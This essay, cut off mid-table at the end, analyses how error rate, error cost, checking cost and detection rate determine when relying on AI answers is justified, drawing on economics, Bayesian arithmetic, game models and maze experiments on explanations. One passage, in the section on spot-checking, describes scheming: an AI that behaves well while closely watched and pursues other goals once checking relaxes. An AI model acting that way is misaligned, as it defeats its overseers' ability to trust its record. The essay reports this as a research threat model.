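# Why AI answers that are easy to check earn trust faster, and how error frequency and error cost shape that trust

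## What it means to trust an AI's answers, and what a check costs

Trust in artificial intelligence concerns how strongly people expect an AI system to be right, and how they act on that expectation. Most of the ideas come from older research on how pilots and plant operators work with automatic equipment, and from economists' studies of markets in which the buyer knows less than the seller. Chatbots have since made such trust an everyday matter. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 63% used generative AI at least rarely, and 70% thought it made mistakes at least sometimes.

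Suppose the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up March sales, then asks it whether to accept $40,000 to settle a lawsuit against a supplier. Both answers arrive in seconds and are equally fluent. The owner can test the formula in a minute by entering five invented sales, adding up the March ones by hand, and comparing the totals. The settlement advice cannot be tested this way. If the owner takes the money, the lawsuit ends before a court decides what to award, and the owner may never learn whether the advice was good.

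After twenty formulas, the owner has a track record, meaning a count of how many past answers turned out right and how many turned out wrong. The owner's expectations can then settle near the chatbot's real reliability with formulas. In the meantime, the one-minute test stops most bad formulas before they reach the accounts. Twenty pieces of settlement advice might leave no such record, and no test stops the bad ones. Easy checks let people learn how far to rely on a source and protect them while they learn. The owner would also find out quickly if the chatbot were poor at formulas, so easy checks build trust only in a system that is mostly right.

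### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar equipment, is the usual starting point. It treats trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help with some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Trust in an AI's answers is then the expectation that they will be right, held while something is at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that the question of trust does not arise without risk to the user, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures something else.

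Reliance is acting on an answer, whatever one feels about its source. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an answer, but so do other things. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. With chatbots, the wish to save effort can instead lead people to rely on an answer. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues skipped checking because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". That reason is about time, so we can't infer much about their trust from it.

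Lee and See mainly wanted trust to match what the equipment can do, which they call calibration. People who trust equipment too much misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Others trust good equipment too little and leave it idle, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Overall calibration is too coarse a standard for a chatbot, because people ask the same chatbot about both formulas and lawsuits. Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning trust that differs from one function of a system to another. A shop owner who expects the chatbot to be right four times in five on every kind of question could be correct on average but badly wrong about both formulas and settlements.

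Relying on an AI's answer is justified when the available evidence about its errors, their consequences and the possible checks supports doing so. A correct answer isn't enough to justify it, because the user might have relied only on the fluent prose. Jacovi and colleagues similarly call trust warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does, such as a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often go together. But a user won over by the interface would keep trusting the model even if its predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a test that measures trust before and after a change in the model's quality. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

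Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling, and they also include handing over a decision that one should have kept. The advantage of the narrower sense is that experimenters can measure it by planting wrong answers and recording what share people accept.

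Overreliance in this sense is judged in hindsight, so even justified trust can count as overreliance. Someone who doesn't check low-stakes answers from a system that errs once in a thousand times will occasionally accept a wrong one, but may still have been justified in skipping the check. It also makes no sense to eliminate overreliance regardless of the consequences, since a person can do that by rejecting every answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that underreliance, which researchers have studied less, can be just as harmful.

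### Error rate, error cost, checking cost and detection rate

Four quantities determine how much reliance the evidence supports, and a little arithmetic combines them into a rule. The error rate (*p*) is the share of answers of a given kind that are wrong. It applies to that kind of answer, not to a chatbot as a whole, for the reason Lee and See give about specificity. The error cost (*L*) is what a person loses by acting on a wrong answer.

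Errors can be infrequent but very costly, as settlement decisions in lawsuits show. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared the parties' settlement positions with the eventual results in 2,054 cases that went to arbitration or trial after the parties rejected a settlement proposal. According to ABA Journal's *Most Plaintiffs Who Reject Settlement Offers Do Worse at Trial*, 61% of the plaintiffs who turned down an offer ended up worse off. Defendants made the wrong decision in only 24% of cases, but in those cases the average verdict exceeded the plaintiff's average demand by more than $1.1 million, far more than the plaintiffs' mistakes cost them.

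The checking cost (*c*) is the time, money and effort needed to find out whether one answer is right. Checking the formula takes about a minute. Checking the settlement might mean paying another lawyer for a second opinion, which could also be wrong. The cost also depends on who is checking, since an accountant may see the flaw in a formula at a glance.

The detection rate (*d*) is the share of wrong answers that a check catches. It is the easiest quantity to overlook, because a check that misses errors feels much like one that works. Suppose the chatbot's formula stops at 30 March instead of 31 March. The owner's test catches the error only if one of the five invented sales is dated 31 March.

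High rates of checking are therefore weak evidence of how many errors get caught. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) surveyed university students and found that 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in their ability to evaluate whether output was accurate. One student who looked up authoritative sources for data and citations conceded that "my judgment is not yet that strong". In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least sometimes, but 11% described checking when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they already knew. Checking on that basis takes little effort, but it misses any error that looks plausible, and fluent systems produce many such errors.

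### Goods that a buyer can judge before purchase, after use, or never

Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can determine before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. A jacket is largely a search good because a buyer can try it on, while a bottle of wine is an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use without paying for further information. One of its examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers whether or not the organ was diseased, so recovery doesn't show whether the operation was needed.

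Car repair has the same structure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that the customer can see whether the car now runs, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe this as knowing that the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. Similarly, when a dispute settles, the advice has worked in one sense, but the client can't tell whether better terms were available.

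These economists were mostly worried about fraud, but a chatbot can give bad advice even when there is no bill to inflate. Their analysis of the buyer's ignorance still applies, and that ignorance seems to have real effects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of seven major operations in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

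AI answers fall along the same scale. A spreadsheet formula is a search good, and so is a quotation that the user can look up before repeating it. A recipe or a driving route is an experience good, because the user learns whether it was right only by eating the dish or driving the route. Answers of this kind build a track record that users can learn from, but they offer no protection against a current error, because the user discovers it only after it has done its harm. That is tolerable for a recipe but much less so for a drug dose.

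Settlement advice is mostly a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard for the recipient to judge even after acting on it. The same is true of answers to many of the personal questions people now bring to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that life choices and ethical judgements have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, which makes overreliance harder to detect where it may matter most.

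Whether advice can be checked depends on the user and on what the advice recommends. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem, and they repeat the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, which gives the customer something to inspect. If the owner refuses the $40,000 on the chatbot's recommendation, a verdict may eventually provide a comparison, but if the owner accepts it, there will be no verdict. Kiser and colleagues scored only refusals because acceptances can't be scored this way, and as *Settlement Malpractice* notes, most lawsuits settle. Even a verdict is a single outcome, and an owner who sensibly refused an offer can still lose through bad luck with the jury.

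A single reply can also contain answers of every type. The chatbot might cite a precedent, predict that the supplier will raise its offer within a week, and call the current offer fair. The owner can look up the precedent tonight and check the prediction in a week, but has no way to settle whether the offer was fair.

### A claim about people and a claim about evidence

The claim that easy-to-check answers earn trust faster can be descriptive, meaning that people's trust grows faster when checking is easy, or normative, meaning that people are better justified in relying on such answers. The two readings are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

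Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they had checked AI output at first and stopped as they came to trust it. This fits the descriptive claim but doesn't show that they were right to stop, since nobody counted the errors they then accepted. A finding that simple tests catch nearly all faulty formulas would support the normative claim even if no user's trust changed. Trust can also be high where checks are scarce. *Settlement Malpractice* supposes that most clients believe their lawyers served them outstandingly in settlement talks, and that most of these clients are probably correct. But a client could easily miss the lapses it lists, such as overlooked tax savings or an offer below the going rate.

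In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors so that, on average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. The shares of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted can be calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates the paper reports.

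| What people checked against | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Trust in the AI (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 74% | about 91% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | about 81% | about 84% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | about 40% | about 98% | 5.4 |

When people checked answers against three paragraphs instead of the full article, checking took over a quarter less effort and they caught at least as many errors, though they also rejected some correct answers. Judged by errors caught, relying on the answers that passed was at least as justified, but trust barely changed. With the AI explanation, checking took even less effort and trust rose by more than a point to its highest level, but people caught the fewest errors, accepting about 60% of the wrong answers.

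The experiment took about 17 minutes and used members of the public who had little at stake, so it doesn't show how trust develops over months of use. But it suggests how a poor check might mislead people for longer than the experiment lasted. The group with AI explanations marked only 13.5% of the answers as wrong, though 30% were wrong. Irons and colleagues think the group's trust may have risen because the system seemed more accurate than it was.

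## The model: how checked answers add up to justified reliance

A rule for relying on answers combines the error rate, error cost, checking cost and detection rate with one more quantity, the value of a right answer (*V*). Suppose a correct formula saves the shop owner $20 of bookkeeping, while a wrong one leads the owner to buy $400 of stock that never sells. The chatbot gets 5% of its formulas wrong. The one-minute test costs about $1 of the owner's time and catches nine out of ten wrong formulas.

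### Use it, check it or leave it

The owner can use a formula unchecked, use it only if it passes a check, or ignore the chatbot and add up the sales by hand, which is the baseline with value zero.

| Option | Average worth per answer | With a $1 check | With a $25 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it unchecked | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* | −$1 | −$1 |
| Check it, and use it if it passes | (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* | +$16 | −$8 |
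| Don't use it | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If the owner uses every formula unchecked, the right ones earn an average of $19 per answer (95% of $20) and the wrong ones cost $20 (5% of $400), for a net loss of $1. If the owner spends $1 to test each formula, only one wrong formula in ten gets through. Errors then cost an average of $2 per answer, and the owner gains $16 after paying for the test.

If the formula instead sits in a workbook so tangled that only a bookkeeper can test it, the check costs $25 and has the same detection rate. The owner then loses $8 on each checked answer and still loses $1 on each unchecked one, so the owner does best to ignore the chatbot. The chatbot is as accurate as before, but relying on it is justified only with the cheaper check.

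A check saves *pdL* on average, or $18 in this example, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the loss avoided. Checking an answer is better than using it unchecked whenever the cost of the check, *c*, is below *pdL*. For checking to also be better than not using the chatbot, the check must cost less than $17 in this example.

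A cheap check can be worth more than a better AI. With the $1 test, a chatbot that gets 30% of its formulas wrong is still worth $1 per answer, while one that gets 5% wrong loses $1 per answer if the owner can't check it. The $25 check is never worth running, because it costs more than a right answer is worth. If it were the only check available, the owner could profit only by skipping it, and only if the chatbot's error rate were below *V*/(*V* + *L*), or about 4.8%. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore, trust or verify what they read, and it contains a similar cutoff. Above a certain checking cost, verifying is never the best choice, so the choice is between trusting and ignoring.

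*The Checking Problem* (2026) applies this reasoning to regulated firms. Confirming a date or sum that a tool has extracted from a document is much quicker than finding it, so the tool is worth using even if staff review every output. In work that depends on judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as much work as deciding, so a tool isn't worth using if all its output needs review.

The table assumes that a check never rejects a right answer, but real checks sometimes do. In the threatened-animals experiment, people who checked answers against three paragraphs accepted only about 84% of the right ones. If the owner's test accepted right formulas at that rate, a checked formula would be worth about $13 instead of $16.

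The table also treats each answer as a single step, but AI agents often take many steps to finish a job. If an agent gets each of 16 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the job without an error only 85% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates how often a person should stop an agent to check its work. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer. The number of checks drops quickly as per-step accuracy rises above 80%, and at 99% one check at the end is enough.

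### How many clean results it takes

In practice, the owner doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from checked answers. Suppose that before any checks, the owner considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each right answer makes high error rates less plausible relative to low ones. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives an expected error rate of 1/(*n* + 2). This is the error rate the record would show if one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer were added to it. The expected rate is 50% before any checks, 10% after eight right answers in a row and 5% after eighteen.

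If an error costs $100 and a $2 check catches every error, checking costs more than it saves once the expected error rate falls below *c*/(*dL*), or 2%. Getting below that threshold takes 49 clean results, or 99 checked answers if one of them is wrong. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.02%, and getting below it takes 4,999 clean results.

Someone who asks ten questions a day and learns whether each answer was right will have 49 results in five days. If they find out for only one answer in twenty, 49 results take about 980 questions, or more than three months. At that rate, the $10,000 case would take 27 years. Someone collecting settlement advice is in this position, and the few outcomes they learn may also be unrepresentative.

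An expected error rate is an average over possible rates, and the true rate could be much higher. The rule of three gives a more cautious figure. If the true error rate is 3/*n*, a run of *n* clean results has only about a 5% chance, so after such a run one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 49 clean results, the expected error rate is about 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 6%.

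| Cost of an error | Checking stops paying below | Clean results to expect a rate below this | Clean results to be 95% confident of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 49 | about 150 |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 4,999 | about 15,000 |

Lijo (2026) uses the stricter standard in *Counting the Bandages*. In one example, an error missed in an AI-drafted document takes ten hours to fix, and checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

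Someone who cares only about average costs can use the expected error rate. But the two possible mistakes differ in size, which is a reason for caution. With the $2 check and the $100 error, needless checking wastes at most $2 per answer, while skipping the check when the true error rate is 20% wastes $18 on average.

The threshold also understates the value of checking, since it counts only the benefit for the current answer. Each result informs later decisions, so a person with hundreds of questions ahead should keep checking somewhat past 49. Once the person stops checking, the record usually stops growing, so if the company behind the chatbot then replaces the model, those 49 results describe only the old one.

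In the formula example, unchecked use becomes worthwhile below an error rate of 4.8%, and reaching that threshold takes 20 clean results even if the check catches every error. If the owner paid for $25 checks just to build up this record, and all 20 formulas passed, the checks would cost $500 and the formulas would be worth $400. The owner would then expect to gain about 90 cents on each unchecked formula, so recovering the $100 loss would take about another 110 formulas.

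### Records that mislead

A weak check lets errors through and makes the AI look more accurate than it is. If 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches only 30% of the errors, the user sees an error rate of 3%. Suppose the owner's $1 test is this weak, but the owner believes it catches every error. The owner then values each checked formula at about $18. But 7% of the chatbot's formulas are wrong and still pass the test, and at $400 each, these errors lead to an average loss of $11 per formula.

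The owner would still be right to keep testing, because catching an error in 3% of formulas saves $12 per formula for a $1 test, whatever the test misses. But it would be a mistake to use the chatbot at all because of this test, and a worse one to move on to formulas with higher stakes because the record looks so good.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. To account for thoroughness, the rule of three can be divided by the detection rate *d*, giving 3/(*nd*). With a check that catches 30% of errors, 150 clean results rule out only error rates above about 7%, whereas a perfect check would rule out rates above 2%. The detection rate has to be estimated separately, for example by planting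 known errors and counting how many the check catches.

Even a perfect check can produce a misleading record if the AI's reliability varies from task to task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI to a bridge. The pylons are the points where the AI knows the answer, and between them it has to guess from the nearest pylons on either side. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. A person who considers an average over 6 metres unsafe would wrongly accept the bridge if they relied on the engineer's figure.

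In the full model, known points lie at random along a line of possible tasks, and the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. Adding knowledge shrinks all the gaps but leaves that ratio unchanged. Gans argues that this is one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. A person's record of their own questions avoids this bias because it counts each kind of task as often as it comes up, though the record can still hide differences between kinds of task.

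Suppose nine of every ten formulas the owner requests are simple sums, which the chatbot gets wrong 1% of the time, and the tenth involves dates, which it gets wrong 11% of the time. The overall error rate is 2%. If an error costs $100 and a check that catches every error costs $2, then checking all of a hundred formulas costs $200, and checking none also costs $200, from two errors. Checking only the date formulas costs $20 and leaves about $90 of errors among the simple sums, for a total of $110. Knowing where the errors are, which is the specificity Lee and See asked for, saves the owner $90 with no change in the chatbot.

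The drawback is that each kind of task then needs its own record. Forty-nine error-free results on sums are weak evidence of accuracy on dates, and ten unrelated kinds of task would need 490 such results. Gans derives a limit on how fast a user can learn an AI's strengths, even with systematic testing. Learning can be quick in a narrow workflow with stable templates, but slow when tasks vary and success on one is weak evidence of success on the next.

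A cautious user who gives the AI only tasks that already seem safe gets no evidence about the rest, and so won't find out if a new version becomes good at one of them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Easy checks offer a way out because they make it practical to try the AI on tasks where it used to fail.

### Why cheap checks give less reason to stop checking

Cheap checks make answers safer to use, but they also give people less reason to stop checking. Checking is worth its cost until the expected error rate falls below *c*/(*dL*), and this threshold is lower when checks are cheaper. Suppose again that an error costs $100 and that the check catches every error. If the check costs $20, the owner should stop once the expected error rate drops below 20%, which takes four clean results. With a $2 check it takes 49, and with a 10-cent check it takes 999. If trusting an AI means no longer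 checking it, the answers that are easiest to check seem to be the last to earn trust.

Relying on an answer that has passed a check is different from relying on the system enough to skip the check, and this distinction resolves the paradox. From the first day, a cheap check justifies relying on the answers that pass, because the check itself provides the protection. People stop checking sooner when checks are expensive, but only to avoid the expense. The owner who stops after four clean results still expects one answer in six to be wrong, and should use the AI only if a right answer is worth more than $20.

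The owner spends $80 before stopping when each check costs $20, $98 when each costs $2, and just under $100 when each costs 10 cents. These totals are all close to the cost of a single error. But cheaper checks buy much more evidence for roughly the same money, leaving expected error rates of about 17%, 2% and 0.1%, respectively.

So far each check has required a fixed amount of effort and had a fixed detection rate, but people can usually choose how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes how early checking catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking takes more work, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. Lijo models a worker who decides how long to check each AI draft. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes later. The longer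 the worker looks without finding anything, the less likely it is that an error remains, so at some point further checking isn't worth the time.

With these figures, the worker should stop when the chance of a remaining error is 5/590, or 0.85%. Reaching that point takes about 12 minutes per draft if the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and less than a minute if it gets 1% wrong. In both cases, errors go undetected in 0.85% of drafts. Over this range, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but no more reliable, while a method that finds errors twice as fast halves the share of drafts with undetected errors. This result assumes that the chance of finding a remaining error stays the same from minute to minute. Lijo reports that it no longer holds exactly under other assumptions.

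A worker who overestimates the AI also looks more productive than they are. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 1% do, the worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of the extra missed errors are counted. Believing that the AI errs ten times more often than it does wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When its instructions put the drafter's error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the correct rate.

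### Trust as checking less often

A person can spot-check answers instead of checking all or none of them. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) treat trust as a habit of checking every time at first, and only occasionally after a run of good results. They ask when this habit benefits a person whose partner might take advantage of it.

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. One of the paper's examples is a sales chatbot, which can recommend what suits the customer or push something more expensive. Each player earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. In the standard version, a player who checks what the partner did loses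 a quarter of a point.

A player who follows tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, has to check every round and loses 12.5 points to checking over 50 rounds. The trusting player checks every round only until the partner has made three more cooperative moves than hostile ones, then checks each round with a fixed probability, *s*. With *s* at 25%, the trusting player makes about 15 checks over 50 rounds and loses 3.7 points to checking. A partner can exploit this player by cooperating until the checks become less frequent and then cheating. By the payoff formula that Han and colleagues give, the trusting player loses about 4 points on average before a spot check exposes such a partner. Lowering *s* to 4% saves another 2.5 points on checks but raises the loss from cheating to about 21 points.

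Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. When checks were free, trusting players and tit-for-tat players both did well, and the best spot-check rate was the highest one, meaning a check every time. As the cost of checking rose, tit-for-tat quickly became rare and the trusting strategy took over, until checks cost about 0.3 points. Above that, players who always cheated became the most common. Players who trusted carelessly did badly whatever the cost of checking. In this model, trust is worthwhile when checks cost enough to be worth avoiding but not so much that players can't start out by checking.

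Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 almost eliminated the trusting strategy in games of about 20 rounds, because one betrayal lost more than the remaining rounds could earn back. The strategy survived in longer games. This need for a longer game at higher stakes resembles the earlier result that a more harmful error requires a longer record, but the reason is different. In the error-rate arithmetic, errors are accidents that occur at a steady rate, so past answers are a fair sample of future ones. In these games, the partner may behave well only until the checking stops, and in that case even a long clean record is poor evidence of future behavior.

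*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares this partner to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals while they watch it closely but pursues other goals once they relax, which AI safety researchers call scheming. The paper also extends the model to other games and to players who make honest mistakes. When players made mistakes, spot checks had a further advantage, because the trusting player missed many isolated slips that would have led two tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other. That benefit probably matters less with a chatbot, which doesn't retaliate. In both papers, players who lose trust never regain it, and the rate of spot checks is fixed in advance.

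Perret and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust in an AI by how often they pay to check its advice, which researchers can observe directly. But people also skip checks to save time, so this measure reflects trust only if the experiment holds the cost of checking and the stakes constant.

### What people hear from developers and see colleagues do

Few people start from complete ignorance, because they have usually heard something about how accurate an AI is. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, combines such claims with experience in one formula. If someone hears that an assistant is right a share ρ₀ of the time, and then sees *m* right verdicts out of *n*, their perceived reliability is

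(κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

where κ is the number of observed verdicts that the claim counts for. Someone who hears "90%", gives it the weight of 20 verdicts and then sees 30 right verdicts in a row arrives at 48/50, or 96%. The uniform prior is the special case in which ρ₀ is one half and κ is 2.

A claim of high accuracy can keep people from learning how accurate an AI is. If checking isn't worth the effort when the error rate is below 2%, a person who fully believes a claim of 99% accuracy has no reason to check any answers. If the claim is false, that person will never find out unless the errors become apparent in some other way.

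Trattner assumes that people check less when an assistant seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and more when they are confident in their own judgement. Simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they had heard that it made errors but never saw any, and 57% when it did make errors. They checked every claim when the task required it. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from observing people. Unlike most chatbot users, the simulated people also learned after every claim whether the assistant had been right, so their record of its accuracy grew even when they didn't check.

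The theory is mainly about how checking affects the person who does it. People practice judging claims each time they test one against the evidence, so an assistant that seems perfect may leave them worse at judging claims without it. If so, the detection rate depends partly on how much checking a person has done before, and someone who stops for a year may catch fewer errors after starting again.

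Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, studies what happens when people also influence one another. In the model, 400 simulated people repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they verify an answer, they learn how good it was. When they accept one unchecked, they learn less and with an optimistic bias, so they may count a wrong answer as partly right. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people saw its errors by verifying, and at 0.534 when they didn't. The gap is modest, and trust was higher in the second case because Biswas built the optimistic bias into the model.

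Peer pressure had a much larger effect. In Biswas's model, accepting answers unchecked became more attractive as more of a person's neighbours did it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people verified answers 29% of the time without this pressure and 0.2% of the time at its strongest setting. Sharing experiences of the AI brought people's levels of trust closer together but didn't change the average. Agreement among colleagues who all use the same AI is also a poor substitute for a check because, as *AI-Augmented Research* points out, readers of the same summary share the same error.

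Making verification easier was the weakest remedy in this model. Under moderate peer pressure, people verified 4% of the time. Cutting the effort of verifying by three quarters raised this only to 12% and did not improve their decisions overall. Weakening the peer pressure raised verification to 17%, and it reached 100% when people could see their colleagues verify and felt a strong pull to do the same.

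That result counts against relying on easy checks alone, since they protect only the people who make them. But it depends on how strongly people copy each other, which Biswas set by assumption. When Biswas varied the model's parameters under the same conditions of a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of verifying influenced overreliance more than any other parameter. Experiments can test how much real people respond to that effort, but most have studied one person at a time, with no colleagues to copy.

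## The maze experiments: what people do when checking gets cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort. Its 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In most earlier experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted its wrong answers as often as people who didn't, or more often, although researchers had hoped explanations would help people catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that these explanations hadn't saved people enough work. When a question is about a short passage, for example, following an AI's written argument can take as much effort as reading the passage.

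In each maze, participants had to decide which of four exits the starting point led to. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people averaged alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, which was the AI's proposed route from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would discover the error. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

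### Maze size, format and money

The first study varied the size of the maze. Half of its 340 participants saw only suggestions, and the other half also saw the route as a highlighted line. The line made no clear difference in 10×10 mazes, probably because people could solve them almost at a glance. It made no clear difference in 25×25 mazes either. In 50×50 mazes, where following a line is far quicker than searching for a way out, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more mazes right.

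Next, the researchers gave 170 new participants the same routes as a written list of steps left, right, up and down. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than those who had seen the highlighted line, and about as many as those who had seen no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference seems to come from the effort of using it. One weakness is that the researchers reused the highlighted-line group from the first study instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions.

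A smaller exploratory study, also with 50×50 mazes, made the errors easier to notice. For 16 people, the highlighted line stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and overreliance in this group was 0%. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, so this group rejected all of roughly 45. By the rule of three, the true overreliance rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the real uncertainty is larger because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The blue marking also requires software that already knows where the walls are. Such software could reject the wrong suggestions itself, so the result mainly shows that people heed a reliable warning.

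In a fourth study, 114 people earned $0.01 for each 50×50 maze they solved correctly in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

| Change | Maze size | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
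| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted line instead of written route | 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted line instead of written route | 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| $0.50 bonus instead of $0.01 | 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates come from a Bayesian statistical model and are not percentage points. They appear to be differences in log-odds, in which case 1.74 means the highlighted line cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about four-fifths. A reduction is clear where the whole interval lies above zero. The line's intervals for 25×25 and 50×50 mazes overlap, so these results don't show that it helps only in the largest mazes. In the 25×25 mazes, the line clearly did better than the written route.

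The last study, with 76 people, measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between a maze worth 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and a maze worth fewer credits that also had an explanation. The second offer started at 50 credits and rose or fell after each choice, so after five choices it was close to the amount at which the participant had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted line in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 mazes. They gave up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted line than for a written route.

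The stakes were tiny throughout. The first three studies paid no bonus. Where there was a bonus, even a perfect check saved at most a fifth of it on average, because only one suggestion in five was wrong. That was 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, so 10 cents was worth 30 seconds of their time and 0.2 cents less than one second. Someone who accepted every suggestion would still have got 80% of the mazes right, almost as many as by working alone. People who checked must have had other reasons, and a few told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes. It's hard to predict from this how the same people would behave if the answer concerned a lawsuit or a diagnosis.

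A maze also has one right answer, which anyone can recognise without special knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first run two studies closer to ordinary chatbot use, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and some saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both studies early because they saw no large effect. They think five paragraphs were still too easy to skim, and at least 17 of the 57 participants in one study who read the longer text without highlights described skimming, scanning or searching. They may well be right, but they proposed this reason after seeing the results. If researchers can blame every failure on an explanation that saved too little effort, the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures the effort beforehand.

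### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached the answer. In the maze, a highlighted line would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit in some other way.

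To support this, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier results. For each, they asked whether the explanation let people check the answer, and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow a check? | Number of results | Did people and AI together beat both? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No | Predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices |
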